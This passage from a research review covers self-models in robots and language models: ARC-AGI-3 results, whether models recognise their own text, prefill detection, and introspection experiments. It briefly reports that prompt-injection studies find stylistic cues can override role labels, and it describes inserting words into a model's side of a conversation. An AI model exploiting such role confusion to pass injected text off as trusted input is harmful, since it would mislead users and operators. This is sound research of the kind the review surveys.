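Chen, Gao and colleagues also tested whether the body model was accurate enough to guide movement. A person placed a small lamp on a table, and a program adjusted the seven joints of the robot's left arm until the predicted centre of the hand reached it. In 44 of 50 attempts, the centre of the hand came within 100 millimetres of the target, which counted as success. The average distance was 51 millimetres. The 100-millimetre limit is generous, but the hand is about 140 millimetres long and could switch on the lamp from that distance. In a harder test, the arm had to pass through a round hole in a board, and did so in 10 of 14 settings.

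The robot could also copy a person's posture with an average error of 36 millimetres, or about 2.7% of its height. It needed outside support to do this because the model describes where the body is but does not include weight, balance or contact with the ground. A robot could use the model to find the joint angles for standing on one leg, but not to predict that it would fall.

### What the robot had from the start

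Chen, Gao and colleagues gave the robot no labels for its body and no measurements of its limbs, but it started with more than the unlabelled streams of numbers that the simulated rat with nine lights received. Ready-made software had already separated the bodies from the background. There were always two candidate bodies, one of them the robot's own, so it never had to detect that it was out of view. The shape model also processed the joints in groups for the torso, arms and legs, which built in some information about the robot's anatomy.

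A fixed camera stood 1.93 metres in front of the robot. A robot with a camera in its head would see mostly its own hands and arms, and its view would change whenever it turned its head.

The robot's most important advantage was proprioception. Its joint sensors are wired only to its own body, so the angles they report are always its own. The robot has to find the visible body that matches those angles. *Vision as Proprioception* (2026) shows why it matters that this information is private. It describes a system that estimates a humanoid's joint angles from video alone, given a description of how that type of robot is built. Such a system could recover the posture of both robots in a picture, but it could not tell from the angles alone which robot was the observer.

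Chen, Gao and colleagues point out that children can distinguish themselves from others before they have a detailed idea of their own bodies, and suggest that this order may reflect a general principle. Their robot is weak evidence for this principle, because they designed it to learn in that order. But it does show that an agent can find its own body without already having a model of it.

### Learning from a camera and commands alone

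Many robots have no joint angles to sense. A soft hand with fingers that bend when inflated, for example, has no distinct joints, and sensors are hard to fit into it. In *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained robots like these using only video and the commands sent to the motors or air valves.

A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. Here the network takes a picture I and produces such a table J for every point x in space:

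δx = J(x, I) δu

where δu is a small change in the commands and δx is the resulting movement of the point. Suppose one motor moves a fingertip three millimetres to the right per degree, and another moves it two millimetres up per degree. Turning the first by two degrees and the second by one should move the fingertip six millimetres right and two up. For a point on the wall, every entry in the table should be zero.

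Twelve cameras filmed each robot for two to three hours while it carried out random commands. The network used one camera's picture to predict how every point would move and how that movement would look from another camera. Training reduced the difference between this prediction and the movement in the other camera's video. For each robot, the network learned which motor moved which part without being given this information.

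After training, one camera was enough to control a robot. To make the robot follow a path, a program searched about 12 times a second for the commands whose predicted effects came closest to the desired movement. A rigid hand with 16 motors reached its target posture with errors of less than three degrees per joint and less than four millimetres per fingertip. The researchers used the hand's accurate joint sensors only to check the result. When they attached 350 grams of weights to a soft platform, the controller still brought it to within about seven millimetres of its target without retraining.

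This is strong evidence that an agent doesn't need proprioception to learn how its body responds to commands. But the picture must contain enough information. Li and colleagues note that a camera may not show whether a walking robot's foot is touching the ground, which determines whether moving the leg moves the whole robot. The method also assumes slow movements and still needs several cameras during training.

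*Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) describes a legged robot that learned to predict its own motion from its motor commands and the view from a camera mounted on its body, again without proprioception. The camera moves with the body, so the robot doesn't have to find itself in the picture. It could also detect damage by comparing the predicted motion with the motion it inferred from the video.

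The Jacobian method comes close to separating controllable factors from exogenous ones. If the commands are random, a passer-by's movements should average out during training, so the network would assign the passer-by a table of zeros. But Li and colleagues trained each network on one robot at a time, and the trained network calculates its tables from a single picture. If an identical robot stood beside the first in the same posture, the network would have no basis for giving them different tables, even though the commands moved only one of them. To tell them apart, it would need information about what happened after a command, and a single small movement would usually be enough.

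## Tests in which people and machines must find out what they control

*Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2023) describes games in which several things on the screen could be the player's own. To play well, players have to work out which one they control. The problem is much like working out which of two identical robots in the same posture will respond to a command, which a single picture can't show. In ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of games, players also have to discover the rules and the goal.

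### The self-finding games

De Freitas and colleagues start from a minimal notion of self, in which an agent represents its body at a particular place and time and tags that body as the one taking the actions. An agent on the grid would have such a self if it represented a block in column 3, row 5, and marked that block as its own. They call the search for the right object "self-orienting" and say that an agent must solve this problem continually.

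The 124 people who played the games were nearly optimal at finding out what they controlled. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which train neural networks from rewards, were far from optimal, although they excel at much more complex video games. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that self-orienting lets people cope flexibly with new settings, and call it a crucial target for engineers.

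The algorithms' success at harder games doesn't contradict this, because in most video games the player's piece always looks the same, so a network never has to find it.

Suppose instead that there are four identical pieces on the screen, and that in each round the keys control one of them at random. Learning to prefer the piece that won the last round doesn't help a network, because the keys will control that piece in only a quarter of later rounds. In every round, the network has to press a key, see which piece responds, and then play with that piece. To do this, it needs some memory of recent frames and key presses. A network that receives only frames would have to work out from its own habits which keys it had just pressed.

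The networks may therefore do worse because they lack the memory that the procedure requires, or because they need far more training to learn it. The comparison also favours people, who have years of experience with cursors and game characters, whereas such algorithms usually start with none. The result is good evidence that ordinary training on rewards doesn't readily produce self-orienting, but weak evidence that neural networks can't do it. The agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained did learn to run new experiments in every episode, though they learned by imitating an expert and not from rewards.

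No one appears to have published a test of any later system on these games. Language models now get the strongest results on unfamiliar games, and researchers have tested them mainly on ARC-AGI-3.

### Puzzle games without instructions

ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, in March 2026. On each turn, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and takes one action. Depending on the game, the available actions can include five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell. A game that offers all of these gives the player 5 + 1 + 4,096 = 4,102 options, or 12 bits per turn, compared with 2.3 bits for the keys alone.

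Players receive no rules or description of the goal. In its prompt for language models, the foundation tells them little more than that they are playing a game and should win it. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols and rely only on basic notions, such as that objects persist and collide and that some pursue goals. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial. Later levels combine several rules, and the foundation checked that random play would almost never solve them.

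The score depends on how few actions the player needs. For each level that an agent completes, it is essentially

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is a human baseline. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. The foundation generally stops an agent at about that point. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

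Only actions in the game count towards the score. An agent can reason for an hour or try a thousand moves in its own simulation without lowering its score. The score therefore favours agents that build a good model from a few observations and test their plans on it.

Ten members of the public attempted each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation's report that people can solve all of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve any given game. The baseline h is the number of actions taken by a player near the middle of those who finished the level, so people who got stuck don't affect it.

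### From below 1% to 100%

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. An agent could get the same score by completing only the first level of every game, using about 3.7 times as many actions as the human baseline.

The scores since then come from different set-ups. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The table shows the main steps, all on the foundation's private games.

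| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Official set-up at launch, a short prompt and no tools |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official set-up at the time |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
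| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | Not stated |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* list, which omits the harness. The list's 99.95% for GPT-6 matches Astra's result with the Provider Adapter, not the Standard harness, so the November scores are probably Provider Adapter scores too. If so, Astra's 62.7% is still the best Standard score among these.

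The two harnesses can produce very different scores for the same model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the scores came from different harnesses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol scored so low because the official harness discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI claimed that Sol scored higher than Opus 5 with its reasoning retained and older material summarised. ARC Prize replied that it excludes such provider-specific settings from official scores to keep comparisons fair.

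Even with the Standard harness, the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months is very large. ARC Prize admits in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines. With the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Other models on the same list still score very low, including some that did well on older tests. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on it, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6%. This suggests that inferring rules from given examples and discovering them by acting are partly separate skills, although some of the difference could come from the harness.

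### World models written as programs

Many harnesses have the language model write its world model as a computer program. The designs differ, but they usually involve a loop like this:

- The harness records every action and the frames before and after it.
- The language model writes a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state.
- The harness runs the program on the recorded actions and compares its predictions with the recorded frames. If they differ, the language model revises the program.
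- Once the program reproduces the record, the agent uses it to search for a sequence of actions that should win the level.
- The agent plays the sequence, and if the game departs from the prediction, it stops and revises the program again.

Suppose the grid contains only a red block in column 3 and a blue block in column 5. The player presses "right", and both blocks move one cell to the right. Two programs fit this observation. In one, the "right" key moves both blocks. In the other, it moves only the red block, and the blue block moves right at every step whatever the player does. Pressing "right" again in open space wouldn't distinguish the two programs, but pressing "up" would, because the blue block would stay in column 6 under the first program and move to column 7 under the second. A good agent would press "up" for the same reason that the four-legged robot chose movements for which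 its candidate body models predicted different results.

In the surviving program, the line that updates red depends on the key and the line that updates blue doesn't. Anyone can therefore read the separation between controllable and exogenous factors in the code, which isn't possible with a lookup table that lists every state. This shows only that the program contains the separation. The activations of the language model that wrote the program may or may not contain it.

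The program also lets an agent plan without using up actions in the game. Five keys allow about 9.8 million sequences of ten presses, and the agent can try any number of them in its program.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists developers' self-reported scores for several such harnesses on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Tycho, which can have a separate builder write and test a program, scored 100.0%. Retrodict, whose rules must account for the recorded history before the agent acts again, scored 99.9%, and baseline1 scored 99.0%. OPINE-World, in which one agent acts while another rewrites the program and tries to make it fail, scored 78.4%. DreamTeam, in which six agents share a program, scored 38.1%.

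These scores don't prove that an agent modelled anything, since ARC Prize Foundation has released a harness that solves all the public games by replaying human moves. Judging by their descriptions, the systems above probably don't do this, but their designers could still have adapted them to the public games, which anyone can study.

### Whether the model or the harness does the modelling

None of these designs requires people to supply the rules of a game. The language model proposes the rules, and the harness keeps an exact record and makes sure the model tests them. Both can matter a great deal, so a high score for the combination can't show how well the language model would do alone.

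In an early example from the ARC Prize Foundation, researchers built harnesses with three public games in mind and then tried them on the rest. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one developed at Duke University. In another game it scored 0.0% either way. Neither game was among the original three, so the example suggests that the gains from such harnesses carry over to some unseen games but not others, although the foundation concludes that they don't carry over.

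Memory and the ability to run code aren't enough by themselves to score well. OpenClaw, a general harness that ARC Prize adapted to give models both, scored only 5.2% on the public games in May. The leaderboard doesn't list which language model each harness used, so the gap between OpenClaw and Tycho may come from the models as much as from the harnesses.

Astra is a better comparison because the model is the same in both harnesses and the Provider Adapter contains no strategy for particular games. The adapter mainly lets the model keep what it has already worked out. Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9% therefore suggests that the model could already learn the rules of nearly all the games but lost some of this knowledge between turns.

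Astra's results with its reasoning effort set to "none" support this. ARC Prize reports scores of 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. If this setting leaves little hidden reasoning to preserve, most of the gain must come from keeping a better record of the conversation.

Astra also wrote its own tools when it had a place to run code. In a harness called PRO-LONG, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and the patrols, and wrote one that checked its predictions against what it observed. Designers of other harnesses had built in this kind of checking themselves. ARC Prize rightly credits these results to both the model and its tools, but here the model supplied much of the method as well as the rules.

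The procedure around the model probably matters more when the model is weaker. The harness that won the first milestone prize in a competition for open-source systems (ARC Prize, 2026) uses a small language model that writes and runs code in a live session. Testing the same harness with a weak and a strong model would show how far a good procedure can make up for a weak model.

Astra's notes contain more direct evidence that it keeps track of which object is the player. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. This is close to what De Freitas and colleagues mean by a self, a body at a particular place and time with a tag on it. But the player may have been easy to recognise from its looks or the first key press, so the note doesn't show how well Astra could pick out the object it controls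 from several moving ones.

### People and language models learning the same games

Scores give little information about how a player came to understand a game, so Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to think aloud as they played the public games. They collected 144 recordings of completed games from 64 people, with nearly 137,000 actions, and compared them with 250 published records of language models, 100 playing directly and 150 in harnesses.

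Liu and colleagues divided the games into 354 rules, each with a condition and an effect. For example, pressing "left" moves the player one cell left if that cell is free. Code inside the games detected when each rule first operated. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then judged from the player's words and actions when the player first understood the rule. Liu and colleagues checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 97.

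| | People | Language models in harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules recognised before they first operated | 4.0% | 7.3 to 11.3%, depending on the system |
| Completed games with at least one qualitative description | 72 of 144 (50.0%) | 17 of 119 (14.3%) |
| Wrong beliefs about rules that the player later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |
| Average number of actions between a rule's first operation and its recognition | 90.8 | 24.4 |

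A player who recognises a rule before seeing it operate must be relying on prior knowledge or on inference from other rules. One person identified a green endpoint as the goal of a maze ten actions before reaching it. Language models recognised rules early more often than people did. Liu and colleagues describe both groups as drawing on familiar ideas. One person thought an object was a teleporting pipe like those in the *Mario* games, and a model compared a game to peg solitaire.

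The games are public, so the difference might also arise because some models were trained on them or on similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation found signs of this with its older puzzles, when Google's Gemini 3 used their colour numbering in its reasoning although the prompt didn't contain it. Language models also write down more of their guesses, which makes early recognition easier to detect.

A qualitative description captures how a rule works without all its details. One person noticed that an enemy followed the player's path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how far behind the enemy was. Another described a grey clone that "followed" them, though it actually replays the player's successful moves, like a pink block that copies a red one after a delay. To play the game, a person has to realise that the clone isn't an independent character, but doesn't need to know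 the exact timing at first.

Language models gave exact descriptions more often than people did (50.0% versus 14.3%). One model listed the five rows that a patrolling enemy visits and worked out that a round trip takes eight valid moves. The difference partly reflects the medium, because someone speaking while playing will naturally be vaguer than a system that has to write rules as code. It therefore doesn't show that people's internal models are less exact than the language models'.

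People corrected 73% of their wrong beliefs and language models corrected 76%, but the comparison is very imprecise because the people had only 15 wrong beliefs. Liu and colleagues point out that the numbers of errors can't be compared directly, because language models write down many explicit claims that a researcher can check. People more often admitted that they didn't understand a rule, 79 times compared with 29 for language models.

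People took much longer to recognise rules, but their task was different because they were told that detailed commentary mattered more than speed. All of these recordings come from players who completed the game, so they can't show how often a wrong belief leads a player to fail. The people and models who never corrected their mistakes are the most likely to be missing.

Liu and colleagues also classified the actions that people and language models took to gather information. In both groups, about half of these actions tested a specific hypothesis. People explored without a hypothesis in 40.6% of their actions, and language models did so in 10.7% of theirs. The real difference may be smaller, because another 35.5% of the models' actions combined several kinds of exploration.

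In one example of contingency detection in a natural setting, a person clicked repeatedly without understanding how to move objects along some tracks, then discovered that the arrow keys moved several platforms at once. Players of these games may have no single object to identify as their own, because the keys can move several objects and a click can change an object without moving anything that represents the player.

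### A world that waits for the player

Nothing in ARC-AGI-3 changes between the player's actions, so even enemies stop while the player thinks. A player therefore never has to work out whether something would have moved if the player had done nothing.

Some movement in the games doesn't depend on which key the player chooses. The patrolling enemy advances whenever the player makes a valid move, much as the blue block moves one cell at every step of the grid. But nothing in the games moves at random, as the green block does. The rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and an agent can learn a patrol's route exactly and predict it from then on.

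Players can find out what the keys control much more easily when a game has an undo action and nothing moves at random. A player can press "right", undo it, and press "left" from exactly the same state. Any difference between the two results must come from the choice of key, so one comparison is enough. A player surrounded by objects that move at random needs several presses to rule out coincidences.

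An agent could therefore score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still be poor at separating its own effects from independent events. The scores show that some language models, with suitable memory, can learn what their actions do in unfamiliar worlds at least as efficiently as people, but they are much weaker evidence about the ability that De Freitas and colleagues tested.

Liu and colleagues propose harder games with hidden states, random outcomes and delayed effects, in which a player would have to gather evidence over many turns. Designers could also test self-orienting by adding several identical pieces and switching, during a level, which one responds to the keys, without telling the player.

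## Language models, whose only output is text

In a conversation, a language model's observations and actions are both text. Each token it produces becomes part of its next input, mixed with text from users, documents and other programs. When the model plays a game, however, the frames it receives look nothing like the keys it sends back. The grid game would be more like a conversation if its screen showed only a list of key presses, some by the player and some by other people.

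Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, gives the model no practice at telling itself apart from its environment. The model receives text that others wrote and predicts each next token. Whatever it predicts, the next token it receives is the one in the original text, so its predictions never become part of its input.

### Whether the loop is open

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) compare language models with the brain as described by active inference, a theory from neuroscience. In this theory, a brain reduces the gap between what it predicts and what it senses by improving its predictions or by acting to change what it senses. Kulveit and colleagues argue that language models fit this description, except that they mostly don't perceive the results of their actions. A model's output can change what people write, but these changes mostly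 don't feed back into training, and developers train a new generation only about once a year.

They expect developers to close the loop between what models output and what they take in, for example by training models on their conversations with users or by updating them continuously. They predict that this will make models more self-aware. To illustrate, they imagine a person whose only view of the world comes from dozens of security cameras. Knowing her own hair colour would help her find herself on the screens, but so would waving a hand. An earlier forum post, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, suggests, in a part marked as speculative, that systems that have to model where their own actions come from may tend to develop a concept of self.

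One objection is that the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, already closes the loop. If a model runs a command that fails, the error message soon appears in its input. Kulveit and colleagues partly accept this, counting learning within the context as a minimal version of the loop, but they say the model's actions don't affect its later training.

A model can learn what its actions do from the context alone, as language models have shown by learning the rules of unfamiliar games. But it must already have learned from training to look for these effects. Developers now train many models on the models' own outputs, so the slower loop, which runs through training, is less open than it was in 2023.

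A language model has the most empowerment over its context that its outputs allow, because each token it writes stays there and can carry all of its 16.6 bits into the model's later inputs. But the model's own words contain no new evidence about the world, and a model that treats them as evidence can make serious errors.

### Mistaking a guess for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records don't include what the expert knew. The model predicts the expert very well. At first it treats each box as equally likely, but once the expert has chosen box 1, it predicts with certainty that the prize is there.

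Now the model has to choose for itself and picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, its probability that the prize is in box 1 jumps from ½ to 1 before anyone has opened the box. If it treats the choice as its own action, the probability stays at ½.

The delusion can persist despite contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five levers, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model has learned to predict this expert, and the model then pulls lever 3 several times and loses every time.

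| Losing pulls of lever 3 | Probability that lever 3 is best, if the model's pulls count as evidence | Probability that lever 3 is best, if they count as actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.3% |

The expert is six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it is the best lever, while a loss is only a third as likely. Together these double the odds with every losing pull, so a model that treats its own pulls as the expert's grows more confident each time it loses. In symbols, with θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for the result, the two ways of updating are

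P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and do(a) marks an action that the model itself chose. The second version drops the term P(a | θ), which is the evidence that the action would provide if the expert had chosen it.

Ortega and colleagues ran three games of 20 pulls with each version. The model that treated its pulls as evidence settled on a wrong lever in two of its three games, pulling it 19 times in one of them. The other model mostly pulled the best lever by the end of each game. The researchers compare the correction to the brain's efference copy of a motor command.

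A chatbot could make the same mistake. In one imagined example, a user tells a fast-food chatbot that the menu has tacos, not cheeseburgers. The chatbot agrees, but when the user asks again, it returns to the cheeseburgers it mentioned earlier. The problem is larger when the rest of the conversation doesn't make the facts clear.

Ortega and colleagues propose to solve it by training the model on its own actions, a method they call counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what the expert would do, then chooses its own action, which goes into its record of the game. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals the right action, and training improves the model's prediction of it.

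Training a model on its own games works because it changes the statistics that the model learns from. Lever 3 is the best lever in 60% of the expert's games that begin with a pull of lever 3, but in only 20% of such games when the model makes the first pull without knowing the answer. A network trained on its own games therefore learns that its own pulls are no evidence of which lever is best. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs should help for the same reason.

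Recordings of an expert generally can't replace this training, however many there are, because they don't show what would have happened if the model had chosen a different lever from the expert. The imitators that learned to experiment on five variables probably avoided this problem because their expert's experiments followed a fixed routine, which revealed nothing about the hidden pattern.

A language model has to treat the same word differently depending on whether it wrote the word or read it. To do this, its network has to represent who wrote each word.

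### How networks mark the source of a message

Chat software labels each message as coming from the user, from the system (the developer's instructions) or from the Assistant, the character whose replies the model writes. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how these labels affect activations in 25 open-weight models. They placed the same text in each of the three roles and compared the resulting activations, so style couldn't explain any difference.

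In 13 of the models, an internal mark distinguished the Assistant version from the other two. Li and colleagues then asked each model who had written the message, and seven reliably identified the Assistant version as their own. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for the Assistant version and at most 0.07 for the others. All seven were among the 13 models with the mark. If the mark and the identification were unrelated, all seven would fall within that group only 0.4% of the time. That figure treats the models as independent, although some came from the same developer.

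Li and colleagues also edited the mark in six of the models. In each layer, they took the eight directions that best distinguished an Assistant message from a user message and replaced the Assistant message's values along those directions with the user version's. The models then almost never claimed to have written the message. The reverse edit made every model more likely to claim to have written a user's message, but the effect ranged from 9% to 126% of the normal difference. The edits barely affected answers to questions unrelated to authorship.

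In another test, the writer of a message said they had chosen a secret number. A model should wait for a guess if it wrote the message, and make a guess if the user did. The models were not asked who had written the message, but editing the mark still changed which role some of them took.

This is strong evidence that these networks use a representation of a message's source. But the label already states the source, and the model need not have written the labeled text. The representation may be little more than a copy of the label, as if the grid outlined the player's block in white. Li and colleagues also didn't test whether the representation stops a model from treating its own guesses as evidence.

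Role labels don't always determine which role a language model assigns to text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) used probes for five roles, including tool output, and found that cues such as style can outweigh the label.

### Recognising text by its style

Without a label, a model has to recognise its own writing from the text itself, and studies of this ability have had mixed results. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Panickssery and others found in 2024 that several models could recognise their own summaries without special training, and Laine and others found the same for continuations of a text. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), Ackerman and Panickssery showed a model pairs of texts in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second. The chat version succeeded in recognising its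 own writing, while the version with only pretraining did poorly.

However, *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent self-recognition in ten leading models, which tended to pick the answer they rated best, regardless of which model had written it. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models did little better than guessing when asked which of the ten had written a text. When asked whether a text was their own, most of them rarely said yes and scored below 90%. A model that always said no would score 90% if each of the ten wrote a tenth of the texts.

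Even if a language model passed these tests, that would be weak evidence of a self-model. The model could recognise its own writing by its style, as a teacher can recognise a pupil's essay.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice prefills, which are words that someone else inserts into their side of a conversation. For example, they asked a model whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games, inserted text in favour of the option it normally rejected, and later asked whether any of its earlier text came from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never reported an insertion when there was none. Under the most favourable conditions, it detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning.

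Much of this ability seems to depend on superficial cues. Claude models detected inserted reasoning more often if a different model had reworded it, and less often when the inserted text imitated the tested model's own responses. Some models were more likely to claim a coding attempt as their own if it had succeeded, but Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful attempts. A model with a reliable record of what it had written shouldn't make these mistakes.

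*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) supports the same explanation. The study compared texts written in the voices of different characters, or personas. The further a persona's activations were from the Assistant's, the less often the Assistant claimed that persona's text as its own (a correlation of −0.88). The Assistant also claimed a text less often the more surprising it found the text compared with the persona that wrote it (−0.81).

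Familiarity can also affect a model when nobody asks it who wrote a text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is low when a model strongly favours a few next tokens. They report that entropy is three to four times lower when a model continues its own text. When five models read answers to the same 20 questions, each had the lowest entropy on its own answers. This is partly because a model's own text is less surprising to it. When the researchers shifted a model's activations towards those for unsurprising input, its predictions became more confident.

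Asvin G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition, but it only requires the network to become more confident after text to which it would have assigned a high probability, without having to represent that text as its own.

Their results also bear on Kulveit and colleagues' prediction. The effect was essentially absent from a model that had only been pretrained. It appeared after training on example answers and became more general after training on preferences between answers, though neither stage used the model's own fresh outputs. Reinforcement learning, which did use them, then strengthened the effect. So this kind of recognition didn't require a closed training loop, although one may have helped. The stages always came in the same order, so the gain after reinforcement learning might instead be due to more training of any kind.

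### Words placed in a model's mouth

Experimenters can rule out style by keeping the text the same and changing only the model's internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked which word came to mind. He forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically replied that it was an accident.

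He then repeated the experiment, but added a pattern that represents "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the sentence. Now the model often accepted the word as intended and even made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern for some other word didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the pattern for "bread" after the forced answer. Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and weaker in many other models.

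The visible conversation was the same in both versions, so the difference must have come from the model's earlier activations, which are private because someone who only reads the conversation can't see them. The model seems to compare these activations with the visible word, much as the humanoid compared its joint angles with visible outlines.

Asvin G. and Lindsey did a similar experiment with an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to think of a food, forced its answer to begin with haggis, and had it report whether someone else had started the answer. In five topics where the model reliably detected forced openings, it gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone else had. They then replaced the network's stored record of the question with that of a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.

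The part of the change that involved surprise did not affect the model's verdict, so familiarity is an unlikely explanation. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. But the new record came from a different question, so the model may instead have judged that the answer fitted the question. This explanation is less likely in the experiment with "bread", because Lindsey checked that models could still repeat the original sentence.

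In his best-known experiment, Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models reported no injected thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists several replications in open models. In one, Rivera and Africa trained models for the task. The trained models detected up to 95.5% of injections with no false alarms, and named 71.2% of injected concepts that were not part of the training.

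Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that the models may notice only that something is unusual. They added trials in which a prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any intervention on its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials, despite instructions to distinguish the two cases. This is a serious problem for the claim that models specifically detect interference with their activations.

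Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that a model may be able to pass some of these tests without any general ability to inspect itself. They altered a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in pretraining, a linear probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of the base model's training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The probe scored 37.2% even on an untrained network. The alteration leaves an obvious trace, which a model could learn to report without inspecting itself more generally.

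These objections apply less directly to the "bread" experiment. A general sense that something was unusual wouldn't make a model accept the word, and injecting an unrelated word didn't have the same effect. The result is good evidence that some models use a record of their earlier internal state to judge whether an output was theirs. It doesn't show that they represent this record as their own intention, since a mechanism that only checked whether the word matched the record would give the same answers.

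### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model might also know things about itself that nobody could learn from watching it. Binder and others tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024) by training two models on the same records of the first model's behaviour and asking both hypothetical questions about the first, such as how it would respond to a given prompt. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model could, even when the second was stronger. The method did not work well for long outputs or for tasks unlike those in training.

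The first model seems to have used something that wasn't in the records. Singh and colleagues point out that it could be simulating its own processing, which would not require a separate self-model. Similarly, a player can correctly predict which key she would press by imagining the situation and seeing which key she chooses, without any stored description of her habits.

Another explanation, from Song and others in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), is that the two models may simply differ in their training data or in how they learn. According to Lindsey's summary of their findings, models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model predicts itself no better than this similarity would explain. To test the idea fully, researchers would need a second model almost identical to the first.

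*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, using a benchmark designed to distinguish self-modelling from inferences an outside observer could make. It reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, although success doesn't transfer easily between models or tasks. This suggests that the models have several narrow abilities, in which case a good result on one kind of question is weak evidence of ability on the others.

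The clearest evidence of stored self-knowledge comes from models trained to have new habits. Plunkett and others trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features of the options. According to Lindsey, the models could then report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Style can't explain this, and general knowledge can't either, because the weights were random. Singh and colleagues note that the models may have stored the weights as facts about themselves during training, without observing their own decisions as they made them. That would still be a self-model of the agent's outputs, though only of the habits it learned in training.
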